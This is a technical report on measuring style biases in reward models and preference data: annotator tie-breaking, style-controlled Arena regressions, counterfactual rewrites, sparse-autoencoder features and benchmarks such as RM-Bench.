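Detecting a rate of 52% takes about 4,900 near-ties, compared with about 780 for 55%, 190 for 60% and 30 for 75%. These figures count only pairs whose two responses differ in the feature being tested. If 45% of near-ties differ in their use of Markdown (the simple code for headings, lists and bold type), detecting a 55% rate takes about 1,700 near-ties in total. Testing 20 features separately at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by 20 prevents most false alarms but roughly doubles the number of near-ties required.

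These calculations treat the choices as independent. That is reasonable for describing the habit in one dataset, but not for predicting what new annotators will do. Suppose 20 people did the labelling and their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. As an estimate for annotators in general, their average has a standard error of about 2.5 points, however many pairs each person judges. Adding more annotators would reduce that error.

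### Separating style features

Counting wins one feature at a time cannot tell lists from length, because lists usually make an answer longer. A logistic regression on the near-ties can estimate the two together:

log-odds that the first response wins = a + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is the difference between the responses in one style feature, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. The constant *a* measures any preference for the response shown first or second. The auditor then fits a separate regression to the clear pairs, adding a term for which answer is right. In the worked example, the style weight would be 1.10 for the near-ties and zero for the clear pairs, a difference that can't be seen from the single weight of 0.84.

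Arena votes show how much the choice of features can matter. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organization that then ran Chatbot Arena, adds style features to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models. Every model has its own coefficient, which represents its strength, while the style coefficients apply to all models. Each style feature is the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, and then normalized. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) therefore count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens do not. The regressions gave these style coefficients:

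| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Adding length cuts the coefficient for lists by nearly three quarters. An auditor who tested lists alone would have attributed to them an effect mostly associated with length. With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

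The length coefficient probably overstates how much annotators like length itself. LMSYS cautions that an unmeasured property, such as step-by-step reasoning in response to a hard question, could make answers both longer and better. The regression also covers clear pairs and near-ties together, so its coefficients, like the pooled 67.5%, don't isolate how annotators break near-ties. Arena could estimate this more directly by fitting the regression separately to prompts on which users often call a tie.

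Arena has kept the basic method. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang present the same regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, on the company's current site, and again describe length as the dominant style factor. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji use and emotional tone. Its length coefficient, fitted to votes on newer models, is 0.238, close to the original. In May 2026, Arena also added two features unrelated to style after finding new biases in votes from converted chats. Users favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Other rankings based on human votes use similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, Markdown and response loading time.

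A regression can only estimate the effects of the features it includes. If enthusiastic answers win and also tend to contain lists, a regression without a measure of enthusiasm will attribute its effect to the lists. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, call this kind of problem under-determination, since a choice between options that differ in many ways does not reveal which difference mattered. They used language models to find named dimensions along which options differ in four domains. Fifteen dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses, while sets of 10 or 15 dimensions captured 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. A list of four style features therefore probably omits most of the ways two responses differ.

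### Finding features without choosing them in advance

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features in the data instead of starting with a list. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then breaks this difference down. They use 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from examples, and a second one labels new pairs using only that description. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these labels match its activity. Finally, they run a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in word count.

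They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Correctness is therefore less likely to decide the remaining pairs, but these aren't necessarily near-ties, because the responses can still differ in relevance or completeness. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted wins across the datasets. On Arena, 45% of pairs differed in Markdown-style formatting, and a response's predicted win rate was 19 percentage points higher with this formatting than without it. If the effect is symmetric, the formatted response wins about 60% of those pairs.

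Other preferences changed direction from one dataset to another. Arena users liked an informal tone, while annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, disliked it more than any other feature tested in both datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An auditor can't assume that a tie-breaking rate from one dataset applies to another.

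The way developers generate responses also determines which annotator habits can appear in the data. PRISM sampled answers from 21 different models, so the pairs differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment, another dataset, had one model write all the candidate answers with instructions to express diverse values, so the answers differ more in content and have a fairly consistent style. If both responses in every pair have the same layout, annotators cannot express a preference about layout.

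The features are only correlated with the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn such a feature whether or not it influenced the annotator. Correlation may therefore be enough to predict what the model will learn, but deciding how to repair the data requires separate tests of whether the features caused the choices.

### What annotators disagree about

If annotators often disagree about verbosity and format, they may not break ties consistently enough for a reward model to learn anything from their choices. Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that annotators disagree, with diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref (weighted kappa 0.268) and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa 0.389). For HelpSteer2, they inferred preferences from the separate helpfulness scores.

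These percentages don't measure how many pairs are near-ties. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, but excluded it if every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference, which removes many of the likeliest near-ties. The percentages also include strong disagreements. In 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

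To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. They developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, then checked their own consistency on 50 more from each and found moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
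|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The other four categories concern refusals. Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that annotators favour longer answers overall, but stress that individuals often disagree. They argue that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than mistakes.

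The taxonomy doesn't record which side of a disagreement more annotators took. A dataset in which 75% of annotators prefer the longer answer and one in which 50% do would both contain many disagreements about verbosity. To find out whether annotators habitually favor longer answers, someone would have to count how often the longer answer wins in each category.

### When a majority is enough

A reward model usually isn't told who labelled a pair, so it can learn a tie-breaking habit even if individual annotators constantly disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the list in a near-tie and 40% always choose plain prose. If each pair goes to a random annotator, the reward model trains on the same data as if every annotator chose the list 60% of the time.

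Annotators can share a habit of choosing the list in near-ties even when their agreement is low. If the list is equally likely to appear first or second, and two randomly chosen annotators each choose it with probability q, ordinary unweighted kappa for near-ties is (2q − 1)². A rate of 60% gives a kappa of 0.04, which looks like noise, and even a rate of 75% gives only 0.25. Across all the pairs in the worked example, kappa would be 0.28, and a reward model trained on them would learn a large style weight. If annotators instead broke near-ties by tossing a coin but chose the right answer in 98.6% of clear pairs, kappa would still be 0.28, but the model would learn no style weight.

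Annotators can disagree about format and still produce a lopsided set of labels, as they did in the Community Alignment dataset. Many of them judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate individual preferences. They disagreed far more about paragraphs versus bulleted lists than about any other feature, yet only an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Across the dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted win rate by 48 percentage points. If the effect is symmetric, lists win about 74% of these comparisons, close to the rate assumed in the worked example. The estimate covers all pairs, not only near-ties, and the answers may differ in ways that weren't measured.

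Combining several annotators' choices by majority vote strengthens their shared preference for a style. With three independent votes per near-tie, a style that each annotator picks 60% of the time wins 65% of the majority votes, and one that each picks 75% of the time wins 84%. The reward gap that fits the near-ties rises from 0.41 to 0.61 in the first case and from 1.10 to 1.69 in the second. Majority voting also picks the right answer in more of the clear pairs, so the weight on substance grows. Training on every annotator's choice separately keeps the original rates.

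If annotators break most near-ties in favor of style, the reward model gives style a positive weight, but that weight can be too small to matter. When they favor style in 60% of near-ties and the rest of the easier case is unchanged, the fitted weights are 0.32 for style and 1.42 for substance, so it would take more than four steps of style to outweigh a right answer. If only 10% of the pairs were near-ties, the style weight would fall to about 0.06. The style weight therefore depends on the share of near-ties as well as how annotators break them.

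The lean must also hold across a majority of labels, not just a majority of annotators. If the 18% who prefer paragraphs had done most of the labelling, the labels could favour paragraphs overall. If the two groups supply equal numbers of equally consistent labels, the average lean is zero and there is no overall style weight to learn.

An even split can hide habits that depend on the prompt. Annotators might choose lists in 80% of near-ties about recipes and 20% of near-ties about grief. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall rate is 50%. A linear model with one style weight would learn no preference about lists from these near-ties, but a neural network that reads the prompt could learn to reward lists for recipes and penalize them for grief. The same can happen with length if people prefer 100 words to 50 but 500 to 1,000. Computing the rate separately by type of prompt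 and by range of length would reveal both patterns, though each subgroup would need as many near-ties as the whole dataset did to detect a habit of the same size.

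## Testing a reward model for style preferences

Lopsided labels could teach a reward model to prefer a style, but an auditor has to score responses with the trained model to find out whether it learned that preference. The easiest test uses pairs that people have already called ties. Other tests need rewritten responses, labelled features or access to the model's internal activations.

### Scoring tied pairs

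If people consider two responses equally good, a reward model that matches their judgment should reward both about equally. The auditor scores both responses in each tied pair and converts the reward gap into a probability.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also ran a larger public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the MultiPref pairs. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. Ties are pairs that most annotators rated equal, and agreed preferences are pairs in which no annotator went against the majority's choice.

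| Reward model | Ties | Agreed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MultiPref, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on MultiPref, every label | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, every label | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Skywork 27B, tested on MultiPref | 0.76 | 0.84 |

All the models scored tied responses differently, though the gap was smaller than for responses with an agreed winner. The Skywork model's figure of 0.76 for tied responses corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.15, and its 0.84 for responses with an agreed winner corresponds to a gap of about 1.66. In policy training, a gap of 1.15 would push a chatbot towards one of two answers that people rated equal.

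These figures don't show that style decided the scores. The response a model scores higher gets a probability of at least 0.5, so a gap in either direction raises the average. A model would average 0.66 if it gave the more formatted response a fixed bonus of two thirds of a point, but also if its score gaps were drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.9. A score gap may also reflect a real difference that the annotators missed, such as a wrong boiling time.

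Keeping the direction of each gap makes the test more informative. For every tied pair in which only one response has a list, the auditor subtracts the reward of the response without a list from the reward of the response with one, then averages the results. Averaging cancels out random gaps and leaves any consistent bonus for lists. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.9, 200 such pairs are enough to detect an average bonus of about 0.18.

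Training on every label instead of the majority's choice lowered the MultiPref figure for ties from 0.66 to 0.58. That fits the earlier calculation that majority voting exaggerates a shared lean. But the figure for agreed preferences fell just as sharply, so the change seems to have shrunk reward gaps in general.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the average gap in tied pairs favours lists, it may come from the lists being longer than the prose or containing a useful detail that annotators overlooked. A counterfactual pair removes most of this ambiguity because its two versions of one response differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Auditors usually have a language model write the new version.

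Unfortunately, the rewriter changes other things too. When it turns the plain egg answer into a list, it may also tidy the punctuation and add a friendlier opening, and either change could raise the reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. The rewriter first turns the plain answer into a list, then turns that list back into plain prose. The auditor sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites, since both carry the rewriter's habits:

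effect of the list = r(rewritten as a list) − r(rewritten back into prose)

If the original is a list, the rewriter turns it into prose, and the auditor still subtracts the prose version's reward from the list version's. The average difference over many responses is the style weight for lists. Separate averages for responses that began as prose and those that began as lists are also useful, because the two effects can differ. For example, the original lists may have answered questions that suit a list.

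Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews received a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Rewriting the review again to start with a vowel left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore make an opening vowel appear to lower the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

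The method cancels the rewriter's unwanted changes if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the reward and the feature's effect simply add together. Typo correction meets the first condition because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions. Rewrites for length may not meet it, because a rewriter may add a fact to make an answer longer and drop one to make it shorter. The longer version would then contain more substance whichever way the rewrite went. The auditor has to read a sample of the pairs to see how often this happens, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective.

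On several leading public reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones gave a much larger length effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The extra rewriting is cheap, as they rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

### Skew and miscalibration

Two simple rates summarize how a model scores counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define them as follows:

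- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

Miscalibration here means how often the model and people choose differently on individual pairs, not whether a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. It can be high even when the model's skew matches people's. For example, if a model and a group of people each pick the longer answer half the time, but independently of each other, they disagree on half the pairs.

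Bharadwaj and colleagues measured both rates for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries per feature. The queries for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them using the RATE method.

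Three crowdworkers judged each pair for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged each pair for vagueness because it required expertise. Excluding ties and fully split votes left 85 to 98 pairs per feature. The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset from Skywork. They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges that compare two responses directly.

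The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

People and reward models largely agreed on structure. They chose the structured version about as often as each other, and miscalibration was about 15%, the lowest of the five features. On length, the human majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. On jargon, people chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs and the models chose it in 47.5%, with miscalibration above 50%. At those rates, models choosing independently of human preferences would have a miscalibration of 49%, so the models' scores on jargon carried essentially no information about the human choice.

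People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, but the LLM judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human annotators with LLM judges could therefore add a preference for sycophancy that the human labels would not have contained.

#### Human skew as a tie-breaking rate

If the rewriting works, each counterfactual pair is a deliberately made near-tie, so the human skew estimates the tie-breaking rate, q, more directly than most preference datasets can. The skew overstates how strongly individual annotators lean, because each choice is the majority of three votes. If all annotators have the same q and vote independently, a majority rate of 90% corresponds to a q of about 80%, and a majority rate of 33.7% to a q of about 39%.

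On this reading, people break ties strongly in favour of structure, and the reward models have learned to do the same. When the manufactured ties differed in length or jargon, people tended to choose the shorter or less technical answer, but the models favoured the longer or more technical one more often than people did. A liking for such answers among these judges cannot explain the difference. The people who labelled the training data may have broken ties differently, or the models may have learned these preferences in another way.

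The researchers looked for a source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These rates cover all pairs, not just near-ties, so the structured or technical responses may have been preferred partly because their substance was better.

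The 65.5% win rate for structure and the 89.5% skew toward it measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that training amplified the preference. Skew measures how often the structured version scores higher, but not by how much. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, and a model that learned exactly this gap would score the structured version higher in every pair that differed only in structure, which is a skew of 100%. To check whether a model exaggerates a preference, an auditor should therefore compare the average reward gap with the log-odds of people's choices.

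Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Inconsistent voting could shrink a human correlation towards zero but would not turn a positive one negative, so the difference in sign is better evidence of a real divergence than the difference in size. The average does, however, hide the agreement between people and the model on structure.

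#### Weaknesses in the pairs

Some of the pairs differ in more than style. In the paper's example for length, the short answer is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer adds a recommended duration and a reference to cortisol, which adds both information and jargon. The vague responses cover more topics in less depth, which is partly a difference in substance. In the paper's example, the vague answer is also divided into labeled parts, while its counterpart is mostly prose.

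In the structure test, the second rewrite was supposed to remove the structure, but the appendix prints the instruction for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.

The samples are also small. The human judges chose the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs (34%), with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is enough to show that these judges preferred shorter versions, but not to measure small differences between reward models.

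### When style competes with correctness

Skew shows which style a reward model prefers when two responses are equal in substance, but not whether that preference is strong enough to make it score a wrong answer above a right one. To test that, an auditor needs pairs in which only the wrong answer has the preferred style.

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, provides response pairs for this test. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes its data as three acceptable and three inferior responses to each of about 1,330 prompts, with each set of three containing a concise response, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one in Markdown. Pairing every acceptable response with every inferior one gives nine pairs per prompt, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as three equal groups. The better response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, both responses have the same style in Normal pairs, and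 the worse response has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs.

In the worked example, the fitted model has a substance weight of 1.60 and a style weight of 0.84. It would score 100% on Easy and Normal pairs but 67% on Hard pairs, where it fails only when the wrong answer is two steps ahead in style. In the harder case, with weights of 0.46 and 0.74, it would still score 100% on Easy and Normal pairs but 0% on Hard pairs. A benchmark that matches the two responses in style would therefore not detect the problem at all.

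A model that ignored style would get the same score on all three groups. If a model scores higher on Easy than on Normal and lower on Hard, it rewards elaborate style. The opposite order suggests that it penalizes style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections raised Hard scores but consistently lowered Easy ones. Easy scores should fall somewhat when a model stops rewarding style, because style had been helping it choose the right answer on those pairs. But a developer who reports only the Hard score could mistake a new penalty on style for an improvement.

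Recent scores are discouraging. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on the Hard pairs and two other sets. Arena-StyleConflict contains Arena comparisons in which style conflicts with the users' choice, and JudgeBiasBench tests for several biases. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model, before any correction, gave the preferred response the higher reward. Random scoring would give 50%.

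| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 22.9 | 73.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 20.3 | 63.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 58.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9 | 34.1 | 70.1 |
| Average | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |

On average, the models did little better than chance on RM-Bench when the worse response had the more elaborate style. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. RM-Bench also provides relatively little evidence about ordinary conversation, since 529 of its prompts are about mathematics and only 129 are chat, according to the counts in *RightDiff* (2026).

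The low scores on Arena-StyleConflict are harder to interpret. If users choose the more styled response in 75% of near-ties, a reward model that predicts this rate exactly will still pick the wrong response in the other 25%, and it will score near zero on a test set made up of those exceptions. So a low score shows that a model favors style, but not that it favors style more than users do. Rankings also differ between test sets. The Skywork model is best on two of them and second worst on the third, so one benchmark is not enough to show that a model doesn't favor style.

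Newer models can also have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading the general benchmark RewardBench 2. They had a language model expand correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared each version with an incorrect answer of about 184 words. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the shorter correct answers over the incorrect ones, but often chose the longer correct answers. Several newer models did worse with the longer version, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

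All five reward models favored a confident tone. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. Their ideal model would rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. But every model usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

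The researchers also had users suggest a wrong answer to questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. Depending on the model, it gave the higher reward to agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. This experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the response that agrees with the user is also wrong.

### Regressing reward on labelled features

Writing counterfactual pairs for every possible feature is laborious. A regression can screen many features at once using responses that already exist. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used the following form:

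reward = prompt effect + Σ (weight × feature) + error

The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common, so the weights depend on how the responses differ. The researchers applied the regression to HH-RLHF, using GPT-4-turbo to label each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. To limit overlap between features, they removed any feature that the others could largely predict.

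The study compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with HH-RLHF and the other without it. In the model trained without HH-RLHF, harmlessness had a weight of −0.85 and eloquence a weight of 1.40. In the model trained with it, the weights were 2.09 and 0.81. Eloquence was therefore rewarded even without HH-RLHF, and less strongly with it. An auditor who looked only at the model trained with HH-RLHF might have wrongly blamed that dataset for the reward for eloquence.

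The same regression can compare a reward model with its annotators. The auditor fits it once to people's choices and once to the model's reward gaps, using the same pairs and features. Both fits give weights in log-odds. If a tie-breaking habit had spread beyond near-ties, one would expect a style weight in the model's scores for clear pairs but not in people's choices, as in the worked example.

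These weights are still correlations, and unmeasured properties can distort them, as in a regression on annotators' choices. Labelling with a language model also adds errors, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used a different model. Their yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did not distinguish the two responses in 73% of pairs. The researchers read responses themselves and confirmed that many were hard to tell apart, but labels this coarse would also miss smaller differences in quality.

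To check their results, the researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the data in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new disagreement by 12–13%.

A list of features can also miss a particular language model's style, which people recognize more easily than they can describe. Fein and colleagues measured this by calculating how likely each response was under one language model compared with several others. They correlated that relative likelihood with the reward, using 4,800 responses and ten language models. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how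 rewards rank the responses. Some of this correlation could reflect real quality, since a response that resembles a better model's writing may also be better.

### Reading the model's internal features

All these tests require someone to suspect a feature first. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, can also find them inside a reward model. They break down the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it uses to represent a response, into a few active features that a person can often recognize.

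*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied the method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. Each of six autoencoders found 32,000 features in a different layer of the model. Switching off every feature in turn would have taken a lot of compute, so the paper used an approximation to select the 300 that seemed to affect the reward most, then switched those off one at a time and measured the change in reward.

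One group of features responded to the phrase "Thank you. No problem!" Adding it to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the reward, although it added no information. An apology that conceded the user was right had a similar effect. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the reward.

An auditor can check features like these against the training data. A reader of the post found 940 pairs in HH-RLHF in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred response did. The model's lower scores for responses with web addresses therefore match its training labels, even though Anthropic's researchers had noticed crowdworkers favouring responses with broken links. The count doesn't distinguish near-ties from pairs in which one response lost because it contained an invented link.

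Switching off the relevant features rarely removed the whole effect. With four of the "thank you" features off, the phrase usually still raised the reward, so other parts of the model must have contributed. The author also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps. These pairs are useful for finding powerful features, but they leave out most near-ties, where the gaps should be small.

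*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features. The features still need names, which GPT-4o writes after reading texts that activate each one. Features that rarely activate remain unnamed. This design also requires training a new reward model, so it cannot be used to audit an existing one.

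A feature with a plausible name may track the named attribute only weakly. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and matched each of several attributes, such as length and confidence, to the feature that tracked it most closely. On new data, the average correlation was only 0.26, so the typical feature accounted for about 7% of the variation in its attribute. Training the autoencoder with labelled examples and controlled rewrites raised the correlation to 0.55, or about 30% of the variation. Switching off a feature named "length" could therefore leave most of a length preference in place, or remove something else.

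Another reader of the post pointed out that developers already find such cues by reading high-scoring responses and editing them to see what changes the reward. The author replied that features could help isolate a cue, but had not compared the two approaches. With either approach, developers still need counterfactual pairs to measure how much a suspected cue raises the reward when the substance stays the same.

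## Telling tie-breaking from other causes

A reward model that favours numbered lists may have learned this from how annotators broke near-ties. At least five other explanations fit the same test results, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People value the style even in clear pairs | The right answer wins more often when it is also the more styled one |
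| Style accompanies substance (leakage) | The style weight falls as the model gets better at recognizing right answers |
| The winners came from a model with its own formatting habits | The style weight falls if both responses in every training pair come from one model |
| The base model already leaned towards the style | The same training pairs give different style weights on different base models |
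| The loss favours pairs that lie far apart inside the model | The style weight changes if training evens out the pull of near and distant pairs |

Several of these can be true of one reward model, so an auditor needs to estimate how much each contributes.

### Style in clear pairs

Annotators may favour lists even when one answer is clearly better. In the worked example, they choose the right answer in 80% of clear pairs, whatever its style. Suppose instead that one step of style always adds log 3 (about 1.10) to the log-odds, enough to produce a 75% win rate in near-ties. The right answer would then win 92% of clear pairs when it is more styled and 57% when it is plainer. A style weight of 1.10 would accurately describe these choices. A developer might still not want that weight, but relabelling the near-ties would leave much of the preference in the data.

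In the MultiPref dataset, the preference for length and formatting extends beyond the pairs that annotators called ties. *BA-DPO* (2026) drops the 26% of judgments that were tie votes. In 59% of the remaining judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won in 73% of those judgments. When the responses differed in formatting, annotators chose Markdown by 2.7 to 1. These annotators could have called a tie, so most of them presumably thought they saw a difference. Some may have seen it only because they like long answers, but many of the longer answers may have been more complete.

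If the longer responses were also better in content, length could gain reward through leakage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an effect that depends on this kind of overlap, in which reward models rely on several correlated style features that each carry some signal about quality. Some evidence suggests that this happens with length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared rewritten answers that differed mainly in length, the human majority chose the longer one in only a third of pairs. The longer MultiPref responses may therefore have won largely because of their content, although the two studies used different annotators and prompts.

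Splitting clear pairs by which answer has more style, as described earlier, distinguishes a real preference for style from leakage. If the right answer wins equally often in both groups, any association between style and winning comes from substance.

A reward model can learn to prefer longer responses without human annotators. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one on RLCD, a dataset in which a language model writes both responses and the label depends on the instructions it was given for each. For example, the losing response might come from a prompt that asks for unhelpful output. The longer response won 63% of these pairs. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the model's rewards correlated with length at 0.67 on average, close to the 0.72 for a model trained on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers.

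The researchers then balanced the RLCD data so that winners were longer than losers as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. The correlation barely changed, to 0.62, whereas the same balancing lowered it to −0.13 on WebGPT. The preference on RLCD may have persisted because of other features that accompany length, but annotators' tie-breaking habits cannot explain it.

### The model that wrote the winner

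Suppose a dataset compares a strong model that uses bold headings with a weak one that writes plain prose. The strong model wins mainly because its answers are right, but the reward model may learn to recognize it by its headings and reward those. An auditor can easily check for this kind of leakage, because many datasets record which model wrote each response.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found signs of it in PRISM, a dataset whose responses come from 21 models. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair included in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. A pair's memorization score is how much training on that pair raises the probability the model gives to the human's choice. If the probability is 0.6 without the pair and 0.9 with it, the score is 0.3.

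The researchers then used 84 labelled features of the responses, and details about users and models, to predict these scores. Apart from how strongly the user preferred the winner, the best predictor in PRISM was which models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the models' names, so they must have relied on traces in the text. They favoured the models that people generally liked. When a less popular model's response won, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen pairs.

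In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidate answers, so the reward models could not tell answers apart by author. Instead, they picked up on how the researchers had recruited the users. They did much worse on held-out pairs from users who had at most completed secondary school, nearly all of whom were recruited in a second round. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics.

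Authorship therefore cannot explain the strong preference for lists over paragraphs that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment.

In both datasets, the reward models predicted held-out choices better when the winner was the longer or more complex response, and had to memorize many of the exceptions. In the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs, the winner was often brief, sometimes a single word. Tie-breaking would produce this pattern, but so would leakage or a real preference for long answers.

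The reward models also memorized pairs with a strong preference more than pairs with a weak one. Near-ties could still be a source of style preferences, because a model can learn a general rule such as "lists win" without memorizing any particular pair. For PRISM, the training objective used the strength of the user's preference, which may have contributed to the result. Verhoeven and colleagues describe all these findings as associations, and the individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

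### What the base model brings

A reward model starts from a language model that already has biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Given prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and friendship lower.

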